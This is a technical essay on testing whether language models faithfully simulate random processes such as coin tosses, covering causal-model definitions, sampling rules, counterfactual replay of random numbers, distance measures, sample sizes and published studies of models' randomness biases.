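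With many current models, the observer can't choose these settings. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* tells developers to leave out the temperature and the two common settings that restrict which tokens can be chosen, because some values return an error. In *Temperature in GPT-5 models*, a thread on OpenAI's user forum, a developer quotes an error message from a model that rejected a temperature of 0.1 and accepted only the default of 1. In such cases, the best available entry in a specification is "the provider's default" and the date.

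Some providers may also change where the random numbers come from. Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026) report that three of its models watermark their text and that a non-default temperature can remove the watermark on one of them, which suggests that the watermark works through the sampling step. One common kind of watermark computes each random number from a secret key and the preceding tokens. In the simplest version, everyone who sends "flip a coin" gets the same first number and therefore the same first token. A thousand requests would then amount to one toss, and Simmons's assumption that the random numbers are independent of the prompt would be false.

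### Long replies, conversations and beam search

A language model stops writing when it produces a special stop token, so nobody knows the length of a reply in advance. Simmons handles this with padding. Every position after the stop token holds an empty token, $\varepsilon$ (unrelated to the tolerance), up to a fixed maximum length:

$$w_i = \begin{cases} \varepsilon & \text{if a stop token is among } w_1, \dots, w_{i-1} \\ \text{Sample}\big(P(\,\cdot \mid w_1, \dots, w_{i-1}),\ r_i\big) & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

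If outputs are padded to a fixed maximum length, the output mapping $\tau$ always has the same number of arguments. The maximum could be the model's context window, the most text it can process at once, but recent windows hold a million tokens or more, so Simmons suggests that a human observer might choose a shorter maximum. Prompts can also be padded, in which case the specification should state whether the padding affects the model's probabilities.

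According to Anthropic's guide, a model's reasoning counts towards the token limit, so a request with a low limit can end before any visible text appears. An observer who sets the limit to one token because "Heads" is one token might get only empty replies, which would ruin the test.

Simmons splits a conversation into single turns. If the observer sends $s_1$, receives $p_1$, sends $s_2$ and receives $p_2$, the first turn has prompt $s_1$ and reply $p_1$. The second has prompt $s_1p_1s_2$, the whole conversation so far, and reply $p_2$. The observer can test each turn separately and see whether the simulation gets better or worse as the conversation continues.

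This has two problems. The smaller is that the second prompt usually contains the stop token that ended the first reply, so the padding equation, read literally, makes the whole second reply empty. The equation should apply only to stop tokens in the current reply. The larger problem is that separate tests can miss contradictions between turns. Suppose the observer asks for a coin toss and then asks which side is facing up. A language model that picks at random both times answers heads half the time in each turn, but contradicts itself in half of the conversations. To catch this, the observer needs a model of the coin with one variable for each answer, and a $\tau$ that takes the whole conversation as input. The observer also no longer fully controls the second prompt, because the language model wrote part of it.

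Beam search, which keeps several partial replies going and returns the one with the highest overall probability, doesn't fit the equations. Suppose a reply can begin with A (0.6) or B (0.4), and the best second token has a probability of 0.5 after A and 0.9 after B. Greedy sampling starts with A. Beam search compares 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30 with 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36 and starts with B. The first token depends on what would come after it, so no equation that uses only earlier tokens can produce it. Simmons leaves this case aside as more involved. One could treat the whole reply as a single endogenous variable. This loses the token-by-token structure, but the match equation uses only the distribution of whole replies.

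### Where the simulator ends

When someone types "flip a coin" into a chatbot, the company that runs it usually adds a system prompt, a set of instructions the user may never see. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and some can call tools, such as a program that draws a real random number. Simmons set search and tools aside in the January paper, and the September note doesn't discuss them. But the September definition allows any probabilistic causal model as a simulator, so an observer can include the system prompt, reasoning and tools after deciding where the simulator ends.

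A system prompt is part of the prompt if the observer writes it, and a fixed part of the simulator if the company writes it. If the company later changes its system prompt, earlier test results may no longer apply.

Hidden reasoning conflicts with Simmons's assumption that the observer can read every endogenous variable. Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic launched in November 2026, always has reasoning switched on. Anthropic's smaller Claude Haiku 5.5 omits the reasoning text from its response unless the user requests a summary. The simplest solution is to treat the hidden tokens as internal to the model and count only the visible reply as output. The random numbers from the hidden steps still have to count as exogenous variables, because they can decide the coin toss. If the reasoning ends with "I'll go with tails", the visible answer will almost certainly be "Tails", whatever the last random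 number is. Someone who looked only at the probabilities for the visible word would conclude that the model is badly biased, even if its reasoning ends with heads half the time.

For tool calls, Farzaneh, D'Oro and Simeone (2026), in *Should I Have Expressed a Different Intent?*, offer a useful template. They study a language model that configures a mobile phone network. The user's prompt $X$ leads to an action $A$, the phone network returns feedback $Z$, and the language model uses all three to write a report $Y$:

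$$A = f_A(X, U_A), \qquad Z = f_Z(A, U_Z), \qquad Y = f_Y(X, A, Z, U_Y).$$

Each $U$ is a separate source of randomness. In a coin toss that uses a tool, $X$ is "flip a coin", $A$ is a line of code that requests a random number, $Z$ is perhaps 0.37, and $Y$ is "Heads".

If the simulator includes the tool, the toss can be fair even if the network would answer "Heads" every time without it. If the simulator is only the network, then 0.37 is part of its input, and the network only has to convert numbers into heads or tails. Both boundaries are legitimate, but success with one doesn't imply success with the other. It makes sense to draw the boundary around whatever the claim is about. A company that wants to know whether its chatbot tosses coins fairly should include the tool, while a researcher who wants to know what the network learned about coins should switch it off.

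The boundary can contain a second language model. For example, Anthropic offers an optional fallback for Claude Fable 5.2 that reruns declined requests on an older model. The fallback is unlikely to matter for coins, but a simulated survey on a sensitive subject could mix answers from two models.

### The same random numbers with another prompt

Once the random numbers are separate inputs, we can keep them fixed and change the prompt to see what the same model would have written on that occasion instead. Chatzi and colleagues give the example of a model that writes that its favourite colour is blue, the colour of the sea. If someone changes "blue" to "purple" and generates the rest with new random numbers, the model may thank the user and ask a question. With the original random numbers, it writes that purple is the colour of lavender.

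Chatzi and colleagues do this by storing the generator's state at every step. Restarting the generator from the same seed wouldn't work, because the edited beginning of the reply goes back into the model as input, so the generator would supply its first number at a later position than it did originally.

The result also depends on how Sample turns numbers into tokens. Suppose "flip a coin" gives "Heads" 0.51 and "Tails" 0.49, and "toss a coin" gives the reverse. If a top-2 sampler puts the more probable token first, it returns that token whenever $r$ is at most 0.51. Every number then gives opposite answers to the two prompts. For example, 0.3 gives "Heads" for the first and "Tails" for the second, while 0.9 gives "Tails" and then "Heads". If the sampler uses alphabetical order, only numbers between 0.49 and 0.51 reverse the answer. The two samplers produce identical proportions for each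 prompt, so Simmons's condition doesn't distinguish them, but they give different answers for almost every individual toss. Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024) make the general point in *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* that two causal models can agree under every intervention and still differ on what would have happened in a particular case.

Both research groups therefore settle on one particular sampler, the Gumbel-max sampler. It draws a separate random number $g_t$ for every token $t$ in the vocabulary, adds it to the logarithm of that token's probability, and returns the token with the highest total:

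$$w_i = \arg\max_{t}\ \big(\log P(t \mid w_1, \dots, w_{i-1}) + g_t\big).$$

The random numbers come from the Gumbel distribution, which makes each token's chance of having the highest total equal to its probability. Suppose "Heads" has a probability of 0.6 and a random number of 0.2, and "Tails" has a probability of 0.4 and a random number of 0.9. Adding the natural log of each probability to its random number gives −0.51 + 0.2 = −0.31 for "Heads" and −0.92 + 0.9 = −0.02 for "Tails", so the answer is "Tails". If a different prompt changes the probabilities to 0.7 and 0.3, the same random numbers give totals of −0.16 and −0.30, and the answer becomes "Heads".

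The switch can't go the other way here. A token chosen under the first prompt is chosen again unless its probability falls relative to another token's, so replayed text tends to stay close to the original. Chatzi and colleagues acknowledge that this property doesn't suit every application. Simmons's Sample takes only one random number per step, but replacing that number with a list doesn't affect the match.

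Chatzi and colleagues tested the method by changing one token at a time in replies that two small open models gave to 2,000 real user questions. Text generated with the original random numbers stayed closer to the original reply than text generated with new ones. In another experiment, one of the models invented census records. When the researchers changed a fictional man into a woman and replayed the random numbers, his income usually stayed the same or fell, and for women who became men it usually stayed the same or rose. Comparing medians would not have revealed this, because the men and women in the original records had the same median income.

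An observer doesn't need any of this to apply Simmons's condition, but it can help explain why a simulation failed. If a simulated voter's answer changes when the wording changes and the random numbers stay fixed, the wording caused the change. Sharing random numbers between different models can also reduce the number of samples needed to compare them. *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation* (2025) reports that benchmarks can reach the same conclusions with up to 75 per cent fewer samples this way. However, when people compare the replies of more than two models in pairs, the final ranking can depend on whether the models shared random numbers.

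If nobody stored the random numbers, researchers can sometimes reconstruct suitable ones afterwards. Ravfogel and colleagues draw random numbers that would have made the model produce the text it did. *Gumbel Machine* (2026) uses the same idea to write variations on a student's text, with a setting for how closely each variation resembles the original. Both methods need the model's token probabilities. Tools are harder to handle because researchers may not have access to their random numbers. Farzaneh and colleagues know their language model's random numbers but have to estimate those of the phone network. Even so, their reconstructions of data speeds had an average error of 0.15, compared with 0.28 for a fresh run with the new prompt.

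Replaying tokens can also give silly results. In *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents*, Pona, Kazemi and colleagues (2025) describe a text adventure in which a model meets a bear and picks option 2, which is to hide. They ask what it would have done if it had met a lion. Replaying the random numbers makes option 2 more likely again, but in the lion scene option 2 is to face the lion. They propose carrying over the meaning of the choice, such as caution, and looking for an option in the new scene that fits it.

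### The observer's model of the coin

Simmons specifies the observer completely for the coin toss. The observer ignores the physics of the toss and uses one exogenous variable, $S$, with two values, heads-causing and tails-causing. The endogenous variable $X$ is the side on which the coin lands, H or T. The only structural equation sets $X$ to H if $S$ is heads-causing and to T if $S$ is tails-causing. Each value of $S$ has a probability of 0.5, because people toss coins in a way that prevents them from telling the two values apart. The allowed interventions set $S$ to either value, but this observer never uses them.

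The observer can think of only three prompts, "flip a coin", "toss a coin" and "simulate a coin", and uses each a third of the time, whatever the state of $S$. The output mapping is

$$\tau = \{\text{"Heads"} \to H,\ \text{"Tails"} \to T\}.$$

This is about as coarse as a useful model of a coin can be. A finer one could include the height of the toss and the speed of the spin, but then the observer would have to describe these in the prompts and know how they affect the result. Pona and colleagues similarly warn that, in their own abstractions, too few categories hide important differences and too many add complexity that nobody can interpret, but they leave the balance to expert judgement. A more definite rule is to include a variable if the observer plans to mention it in prompts, read it from replies or intervene on it.

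By this rule, the two-variable model is too coarse for an observer who wants to ask about a two-headed coin. That observer needs another exogenous variable, $C$, for the type of coin, and a new equation in which $X$ is H whenever $C$ is two-headed and otherwise depends on $S$ as before. The model is also too coarse for an observer who asks for ten tosses in a single reply, because a single $X$ can't represent the 1,024 possible sequences, which are all equally likely for a fair coin. A language model that always replied with strictly alternating sides, starting with either one at random, would give heads half the time on each toss, as a fair coin does, but would produce only two of the sequences.

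### Replies that the output mapping leaves unread

A model that answers "H" and "T" in equal proportions fails for this observer, because $\tau$ maps only the full words. Simmons suggests that the fault arguably lies in the observer, and that the simulation would succeed under a wider mapping, $\tau'$, which also maps "H" to H and "T" to T.

Real replies vary much more than this. Suppose an observer collects 1,000 replies. Of these, 450 are just "Heads" and 430 are just "Tails". Another 50 clearly mean heads, such as "It landed on heads!", and 30 clearly mean tails. The remaining 40 contain no result, for example because the model explains that it can't flip a physical coin. Simmons's $\tau$ assigns no result to 120 of these replies. Widening it to cover every clear answer gives 500 heads and 460 tails, and leaves 40 replies without a result.

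No sensible widening covers the last 40 replies, so the observer has to choose how to treat them. The observer could add a third value of $X$, "unreadable", with a probability of zero in the model of the coin. The 40 replies then count against the simulation in proportion to their number. A stricter observer could declare the simulation a failure if even one reply is unreadable. This resembles the rule that Geiger and colleagues use for gaps in a mapping, but it would reject a language model for one refusal in a million. Some observers might prefer to discard the unreadable replies, which leaves 52.1 per cent heads. That figure describes only the readable replies, so it supports a narrower claim, and the observer should state this in the specification.

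The third value seems best for most purposes, since it records refusals without letting a single one decide the result. Its probability can be above zero. Survey respondents sometimes decline to answer, for example, so a model of one should include refusals at a realistic rate. But "I'd rather not say" and "As an AI, I don't have political opinions" should count as different states, because no human respondent would give the second answer.

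The observer can also try to prevent unreadable replies. Developers used to write the beginning of the model's answer, for example "The coin landed on", so that the next word had to be a result. Claude Fable 5.2 rejects requests that include such a beginning, and Anthropic recommends instructions in the system prompt instead. Some services can force a reply into a fixed format, usually by excluding tokens that would break the format. This changes the sampling rule, so it belongs in the description of the simulator.

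In Simmons's definition, $\tau$ reads only the reply and not the prompt, which creates another problem that widening $\tau$ can't solve. Suppose half of the prompts ask for 1 if the coin lands heads and 2 if it lands tails, and the other half reverse the code, as survey researchers often do to cancel out a preference for the first option. The reply "1" then means heads after some prompts and tails after others, just as option 2 meant different things with the bear and the lion. Pona and colleagues use a mapping that takes both the context and the reply as input, and Simmons's $\tau$ could do the same. Otherwise, the observer has to use the same code in every prompt or ask for replies in words.

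If there are thousands of long replies, a program or another language model will probably read them. Simmons allows this, but $\tau$ has to be a function, so the same reply must always get the same reading. A language model that samples its verdicts at random may read the same reply differently each time. The observer can avoid this by storing the first verdict for each distinct reply and reusing it. Whoever reads the replies, the observer should settle the rules for reading them before the test, because choosing the rules afterwards could make almost any output count as a success.

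### The written specification

The table compares the entries for Simmons's toy example with those an observer would need to run the same coin test on Claude Fable 5.2.

| Entry | Simmons's toy model | Claude Fable 5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Network | Chosen probabilities for "Heads" and "Tails" after each prompt | Exact model name, provider and dates of the test |
| Sampling | Top-2 | Provider's default |
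| Reasoning | None | Always on, at a stated effort level |
| System prompt and tools | None | Full text of the system prompt, list of tools, fallback on or off |
| Length of reply | One token | A limit with enough room for reasoning and an answer |
| Model of the coin | $S$ and $X$, with equal probabilities for both states of $S$ | The same |
| Interventions | None used | The same |
| Prompts | Three, each a third of the time | The same three, word for word, each in a new conversation |
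| Output mapping | "Heads" and "Tails" only | A list of accepted answers or a program, and a rule for the rest |

A second person could repeat the toy test decades from now, but the other test can be repeated only while the company that runs the model keeps it available. Anthropic, for example, scheduled Claude Sonnet 4.5 for retirement from its own service on 30 November 2026, and nobody can repeat a test there after the model is retired. An observer who expects others to check the result therefore has a good reason to use a model with downloadable weights, which also lets the observer choose the sampling rule and store the random numbers.

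## Computing how close the match is

Simmons works through the whole test for a toy coin in a few lines of arithmetic. The model in this example uses top-2 sampling and gives "Heads" and "Tails" a probability of 0.5 each after any of the observer's three prompts.

The observer's side of the equation is immediate. The coin is in a heads-causing state half the time, so $M_O(\Pr_O)$ gives H and T a probability of 0.5 each. The language model's side starts with how often it receives each prompt. The observer uses "flip a coin" a third of the time in either state of the coin, so

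$$\Pr(\text{"flip a coin"}) = \tfrac{1}{3}\times 0.5 + \tfrac{1}{3}\times 0.5 = \tfrac{1}{3},$$

and the other two prompts have the same probability. The chance of each output is its average over the prompts:

$$\Pr(\text{"Heads"}) = \tfrac{1}{3}\times 0.5 + \tfrac{1}{3}\times 0.5 + \tfrac{1}{3}\times 0.5 = 0.5.$$

The same sum gives 0.5 for "Tails". $\tau$ then maps "Heads" to H and "Tails" to T. Both distributions are now 0.5 for H and 0.5 for T, so the distance between them is 0 and the model simulates a fair coin for this observer.

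### Three ways to fail

Simmons also describes three failures and blames each on a different part of the set-up. The table gives the total variation distance for each failure and for two models that do well.

| Probabilities after every prompt | Sampling | What the observer reads | Distance | What is at fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Heads" 0.5, "Tails" 0.5 | Top-2 | Half heads | 0 | Nothing |
| "Heads" 0.51, "Tails" 0.49 | Top-2 | 51% heads | 0.01 | A slight bias |
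| "Heads" 0.51, "Tails" 0.49 | Greedy | All heads | 0.5 | The sampling rule |
| "Heads" 0.9, "Tails" 0.1 | Top-2 | 90% heads | 0.4 | The model's probabilities |
| "H" 0.5, "T" 0.5 | Top-2 | Nothing readable | 1 | The observer's output mapping |

Simmons ran the 51/49 model and reports a distance of 0.500 with greedy sampling and about 0.011 with top-2. Greedy sampling always picks the more likely side, so it turns a slight bias into the largest possible one.

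The 90/10 model is harder to repair. Raising the temperature to 2 reduces the odds on heads from 9:1 to 3:1, which still leaves a distance of 0.25. Reducing the distance to 0.05 requires a temperature of about 11. Top-2 sampling would still work at that temperature because it only chooses between two words, but a model that samples from its full vocabulary would produce gibberish.

Simmons gives no distance for the last row. If unreadable replies count as a third outcome that the observer never expects, the distance is half of 0.5 + 0.5 + 1, which is 1, the maximum. A model that tosses fairly therefore scores worse than one that always answers "Heads". With the wider mapping that also accepts "H" and "T", the fair model's distance drops to 0. So it's worth reading some of the replies before interpreting a large distance.

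### Which distance to use

For two coins, total variation distance is the difference between their chances of heads, as Xiao, Zenn and colleagues (2025) point out in *Flipping Against All Odds*. More generally, it is the largest error in the probability of any event. If the distance is 0.06, the probability of any set of outcomes is off by at most 0.06.

Many researchers use Kullback-Leibler divergence instead. With $P$ for the model's distribution and $Q$ for the observer's, it is

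$$D_{KL}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_x P(x)\ln\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}.$$

This comes to 0.0002 for the 51/49 coin, 0.37 for the 90/10 coin and 0.69 for one that always lands heads, so it penalizes large errors much more heavily than small ones. But the divergence is infinite if the model ever produces something to which the observer gives a probability of zero, even if that is a single refusal in a million replies. Swapping $P$ and $Q$ gives a different number, which is infinite for the coin that always lands heads. Jensen-Shannon divergence compares each distribution with the average of the two, so it is symmetric and never exceeds 0.69.

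None of these measures accounts for the order of the outcomes. Suppose an observer expects a survey respondent to answer 4 on a scale from 1 to 5. A model that always answers 5 and a model that always answers 1 both have a total variation distance of 1, although the first is nearly right. Wasserstein distance measures how far probability must move, on average, to turn one distribution into the other. It is 1 for the first model and 3 for the second, so it is better for ratings, ages or incomes.

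Plain total variation distance doesn't work for continuous quantities, such as heights. The distance between any finite list of heights and a continuous distribution is always 1, because the distribution gives each exact value a probability of zero. The observer can instead sort the heights into bins, use Wasserstein distance, or use the Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic, which is the largest gap between the two distributions' cumulative probabilities.

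### How much error to accept

The tolerance $\varepsilon$ should depend on how the observer wants to use the simulation. Beckers and colleagues give the example of the ideal gas law, which is inaccurate for real gases but very useful for understanding and manipulating them.

Total variation distance makes it fairly easy to choose a tolerance $\varepsilon$ because it limits how much the mismatch can change the average result of a decision. If the best and worst outcomes differ in value by $V$, replacing the real coin with the simulated one changes that average by at most $\varepsilon V$. For example, if two housemates toss a coin every week to decide who takes out the trash, a distance of 0.05 gives the unlucky one at most 2.6 extra trips a year on average, which is probably acceptable.

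Security tasks tolerate less deviation. In *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs*, Gu, De and colleagues (2026) asked Gemini models to choose one of four servers to inspect, with equal probability, while an attacker who knows how often the model picks each server attacks the one it inspects least. Even choices would let 75 per cent of attacks through, and choices within $\varepsilon$ of even would let through at most $75\% + \varepsilon$. Gemini 3.1 Pro picked server C 70 per cent of the time and server B for almost all the rest, a distance of about 0.5 from even, so the attacker would succeed 99.9 per cent of the time.

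Repeated use also calls for a smaller tolerance, because small differences accumulate. A 51/49 coin is at a distance of 0.01 from a fair coin on a single toss, but the distance between their sequences of results is about 0.08 over 100 tosses and 0.68 over 10,000.

### How many samples it takes

Simmons's toy models have known probabilities, but an observer usually has to estimate those of a real model from a sample of replies. For a roughly fair coin, the 95 per cent margin of error after $n$ tosses is

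$$h = 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.25}{n}}.$$

An observer therefore needs about 9,600 tosses to estimate the chance of heads to within one percentage point. The margin of error is 3.1 points with 1,000 tosses, 9.8 with 100, and 13.9 with 50.

An estimated distance is also too high on average when the true distance is small, because chance errors in either direction count as distance. A fair coin has a true distance of 0, but the average distance in a sample is about $0.4/\sqrt{n}$, or 0.013 for 1,000 tosses and 0.056 for 50. It helps to run an ordinary random-number generator through the same test to see what score a perfect match would get. Misaki and Akiba (2025) did this in *String Seed of Thought* with samples of 100. Their generator's average Jensen-Shannon divergence was 0.0019 for a fair coin and 0.0137 for a choice among nine options.

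Simmons's footnote doesn't give a sample size for the 0.011, but it reports a spread of ± 0.003. If that is the standard deviation between runs, each run had about 28,000 tosses. If it is something else, such as the standard error of an average over several runs, the runs were shorter.

The number of samples needed grows with the number of outcomes. For $k$ equally likely outcomes and a large sample, a perfect sampler's average distance is about

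$$0.4\sqrt{\frac{k-1}{n}}.$$

Ten tosses in a row have 1,024 possible results, so it takes about a million sequences to bring the average distance down to 0.013, compared with a thousand samples for single tosses. With only a thousand sequences, even a perfect sampler would have a distance of about 0.38, because it would miss more than a third of the possible results.

Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had a version of this problem in *Evaluating Stochastic Collapse and Implicit Bias in Multimodal Large Language Models*. They asked models for random four-digit PINs, 50 times each, and concluded that most models were nearly uniform over the 10,000 possibilities. Their randomness score divides the entropy of the answers, a measure of how spread out they are, by its largest possible value. The formula they give can't produce a score above 0.42 from 50 answers, but they report scores from 0.87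 to 0.99, so they must have divided by something else. In any case, 50 answers can't show that a model uses all 10,000 PINs evenly, only that it rarely repeats one.

To claim an approximate simulation, the observer should check that the distance plus its margin of error is below the tolerance. Suppose the tolerance is 0.05 and 1,000 separate requests yield 510 heads. The distance is 0.01 and the margin is 0.031, so the model passes. With 520 heads, the total is 0.051, which is above the tolerance, so the observer needs more samples before deciding.

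A more common approach is to test whether the sample could have come from the target distribution and to accept the model if the test finds no difference. Small samples pass such tests more easily. *UnpredictaBench* (Abaskohi, Dabiriaghdam et al., 2026) gave models 448 sampling tasks and counted how often a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test found no difference between their outputs and 10,000 true samples. With one output per task, every model passed every task. Claude Sonnet 4.6 passed 98 per cent of tasks with two outputs and 5 per cent with 100. The best model, Nemotron 3 Super, passed 33 per cent with 100. That is a poor result because the threshold was lenient. With 100 outputs, even a coin that landed heads 70 times would count as fair.

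### Several tosses in one reply

If each toss comes from a new conversation with fresh random numbers, the tosses are independent and the observer only has to test single tosses. If the model produces several tosses in one reply, each toss can depend on the earlier ones, so testing them one at a time isn't enough.

Each toss from the strictly alternating model mentioned earlier is fair on its own, so the observer has to compare whole sequences to detect the mismatch. With two tosses per reply, the model gives HT and TH a probability of 0.5 each, while a fair coin gives each of the four possible pairs 0.25. The distance over pairs is half of 4 × 0.25, which is 0.5. With ten tosses per reply, the distance is 0.998.

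Real models make this kind of mistake. Yang and Zhang (2025), in *Failure to Mix*, asked models for two independent answers, each of which should be "1" with a stated probability and "0" otherwise. When that probability was 49 per cent, the first answer was nearly always "0" and the second nearly always "1", so the pooled answers would have contained about the right share of ones. They also asked five models for ten answers at a time, with a 15 per cent chance of "1" for each. A truly random process would give exactly one "1" in 35 per cent of replies and three or more in 18 per cent. Most of the models gave exactly one "1" far too often, and Qwen 3 gave none in 98.8 per cent of its replies.

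West and Potts (2025), in *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, found something similar when they asked models for ten random integers from 0 to 10. They compared a Llama 3.1 base model, which had only learned to predict text, with aligned versions, which were trained further to be helpful assistants. At the larger of two sizes, three of the four aligned versions used the integers more evenly than the base model. But the aligned versions' most common result was ten different numbers, which a random process produces only about once in 650 tries. The base model repeated numbers about as often as a random process would.

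When Gu and colleagues asked for 1,024 digits in one reply, the result sometimes repeated every ten digits. A repeating list of ten different digits contains each digit equally often but is not random after the first ten.

Comparing whole sequences soon becomes impractical because each extra toss doubles the number of possible results. The observer can instead compare summaries, such as the number of heads per reply or the number of repeats. The distance between summaries is never greater than the distance between full sequences, so a model that fails on a summary also fails the full-sequence test at the same tolerance. A model that passes on one summary can still fail on another. *FLIPS* (2026) runs such checks from the standard NIST test suite for random-number generators and uses the flaws it finds in models' number sequences as fingerprints to identify the model.

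### How real models toss coins

Hopkins and Renda studied language models as random-number generators in 2023, and later researchers have found biases in nearly every model they tested. Zheng and colleagues asked seven models to simulate a fair coin toss, 50 times in each of four languages, at temperature 1 and without written reasoning. The following distances are calculated from their percentages.

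| Model | English | Chinese | French | Spanish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.1 | 0.34 | 0.04 | 0.46 | 0.48 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.00 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.40 | 0.48 |
| Doubao Seed 1.6 | 0.44 | 0.46 | 0.20 | 0.28 |
| Grok 4 Fast | 0.16 | 0.02 | 0.14 | 0.22 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.14 | 0.48 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 0.18 | 0.24 | 0.04 | 0.22 |

In 50 tosses, a fair coin gives a distance above 0.14 only about 3 per cent of the time. Of the 28 results here, 21 are above 0.14, and no model is below it in all four languages. *Deterministic or probabilistic?* (2025) likewise reports that biases in random numbers depend on both the model and the language of the prompt.

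Claude Sonnet 4.6 also shows how a prompt distribution can hide a bias. It answered tails every time in English but heads 90 per cent of the time in French. An observer who wrote half the prompts in each language would see 45 per cent heads, a distance of only 0.05 from a fair coin. Reporting the distance for each prompt as well as the average would reveal the bias.

Language models do even worse with unfair coins. Yang and Zhang asked eight models for a single "1" or "0" with a stated probability of "1", using 100 separate requests for each probability. All eight tended to give the more likely answer. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, gave "1" in 2 per cent of its answers when the stated probability was 45 per cent, and raising its temperature to 2 made no real difference. With equal odds it favoured some words, choosing "sun" over "moon" 98 per cent of the time, but it never chose "sun" when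 the prompt put its probability at 49 per cent.

This looks like the failure of Simmons's greedy sampler, but it has a different cause. The software was sampling at random, but the network (or its written reasoning) had already determined the answer. In Simmons's terms, the probabilities are wrong, so a better sampling rule can't fix the failure.

Much of the bias seems to come from the training that turns a base model into an assistant. Gu and colleagues asked for a random digit from 0 to 9 and read the probabilities directly from the network, which avoids sampling error. The distance from uniform was 0.12 for the base version of Qwen3-8B and 0.77 for the post-trained version. For OLMo 3 7B, the distances were 0.11 and 0.65. West and Potts reached the same conclusion from 1,500 draws per model. Their aligned models strongly preferred 7 and deviated from uniform roughly ten or more times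 as much as the base models, by a chi-squared measure. The base models also deviated from uniform, the larger ones more than the smaller ones.

Abaskohi and colleagues seem to disagree, since they write that this later training slightly improved the match with the target distributions. But in their own figures, at least one model did worse after the training. The base version of Llama 3.2 1B passed 11 per cent of the text and code tasks with 100 outputs, and the tuned version passed 3 per cent.

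The evidence on temperature is mixed. Nemotron 3 Super passed about 5 per cent of Abaskohi and colleagues' tasks at a temperature of 0.1 and 40 per cent at 1.2. Gu and colleagues tried temperatures up to 10 with Qwen3 and never got an acceptable match. At the highest settings, the model often failed to put its answer in the required format. A higher temperature weakens a model's preferences but doesn't remove them.

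All of these studies date from June 2026 or earlier, so newer models such as Claude Fable 5.2 may well have different biases.

### Prompts that reduce the bias

Rewording the prompt helps a little. Xiao and colleagues tested four models on 101 probabilities from 0 to 1, with 100 requests for each. Llama 3.1 70B had an average distance of 0.25 when the prompt stated only the probability of a 1, and 0.12 when it stated the probabilities of both outcomes. The best wording differed between models, and asking for more reasoning before the answer didn't reliably help.

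Rejection sampling, a standard statistical method put into words for the model, gave better results. A Python program tosses a fair coin and the language model decides whether to keep the result. To get heads 30 per cent of the time, for example, the model should keep every tail and 3/7 of the heads. Across the four wordings, this cut Llama's average distance from 0.20 to 0.06. A perfect sampler would score about 0.03 with samples of this size.

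The method works partly because the program supplies much of the randomness. If the target is a fair coin, the correct rule is to keep every toss, so the language model only has to output "yes" each time. The program therefore has to count as part of the simulator, and the result is little evidence of whether the network can toss a coin by itself.

Misaki and Akiba's method needs no outside program. Their prompt tells the model to write a random string first and then calculate its answer from the string. One way to do this for a coin is to add up the numerical codes of the characters and answer heads if the total is even. This can be nearly fair even if the string isn't very random. If the characters are independent, the distance from a fair coin is at most

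$$\frac{1}{2}\prod_{i=1}^{n} 2d_i,$$

where $d_i$ is the distance between the $i$-th character's chance of having an even code and 0.5. Suppose each character's code is odd 80 per cent of the time, so that every $d_i$ is 0.3. Ten characters then bring the distance down to ½ × 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.003. A model that uses only the first character gets no such benefit, and the arithmetic also has to be right.

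They tested five models in ten runs of 100 tosses. For a coin that should land heads 30 per cent of the time, GPT-4o's divergence without the method was 0.117 in every run, the value for a model that always answers tails. The method reduced it to 0.010, compared with 0.002 for a random-number generator. For a fair coin, four of the five models improved with the method. The fifth, QwQ-32B, was already close to the generator and got slightly worse, but by less than the variation between runs.

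With either method, a pass applies only to an observer who uses the prompts tested. For example, GPT-4o may simulate a coin fairly well for someone who asks for a random string first, but still fail for someone who types "flip a coin".

Letting the model run code doesn't always solve the problem either. When Gu and colleagues gave Gemini models a Python tool, the code usually didn't set a seed, the number that determines where a random-number generator starts. The tool apparently started from the same seed on every run, so it kept returning the same answer. Telling the model to take the seed from the current time solved this for Gemini 3.0 Pro, but Gemini 2.5 sometimes left out the line that set the seed.

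## Matches that should not count, and stricter tests

Simmons's exact condition requires only that two sets of frequencies agree, so a language model can meet it for reasons that have little to do with coins. The observer may never intervene, errors may cancel in the average, or somebody may choose the output mapping after seeing the outputs. The September note doesn't discuss these matches, but its definitions allow them.

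### A coin that nobody touches

In Simmons's note, the observer never places the coin by hand because the note "is long enough without considering interventions in detail".

This leaves the condition with very little to test. Take the model that answers "Heads" 90 per cent of the time, which is at a distance of 0.4 from a fair coin. It disagrees with the observer about how often the coin starts in a heads-causing state, but not about what happens next. An observer who put that figure at 90 per cent could keep the same structural equation and get an exact match. In general, if a language model answers "Heads" with probability $q$ and "Tails" otherwise, then

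$$\Pr(S = \text{heads-causing}) = q \;\Longrightarrow\; M_O(\Pr\nolimits_O) = \{H: q,\ T: 1-q\} = \tau_O\big(M_L(\Pr\nolimits_L)\big).$$

So every language model whose outputs $\tau$ can map fits the structure of the coin, and only the required probability of 0.5 can rule any of them out. A fair model would still match even if the structural equation were reversed, so that heads-causing states led to tails.

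Many other events happen about half the time. An observer could model a birth with $S$ for the type of sperm and $X$ for the baby's sex, represent the birth with the prompt "flip a coin" and read "Heads" as a boy. If this observer thinks boys and girls are equally likely, the language model that tosses fairly also simulates a newborn's sex exactly. In reality, about 105 boys are born for every 100 girls, so the chance of a boy is 0.512. By that figure, the 51/49 model simulates births more closely (a distance of 0.002) than coin tosses (0.01). A coin can reasonably stand for a birth, as it does in some statistics lessons, but the match is no evidence that the language model has learned anything about births.

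Beckers and Halpern constructed a more extreme case, in which any two causal models are exact transformations of each other if only one context ever occurs in each and the only intervention allowed is doing nothing. For example, one model could describe a hall where somebody always flicks the switch and the power always works, and the other a kettle that always boils. If $\tau$ maps every state of the kettle to "switch on, lamp shining", the hall model is an exact transformation of the kettle model. If another mapping takes every state of the hall to "boiling", the kettle model is also an exact transformation of the hall model. They concluded that the coarse model is almost unconstrained when few interventions are allowed or few contexts have positive probability.

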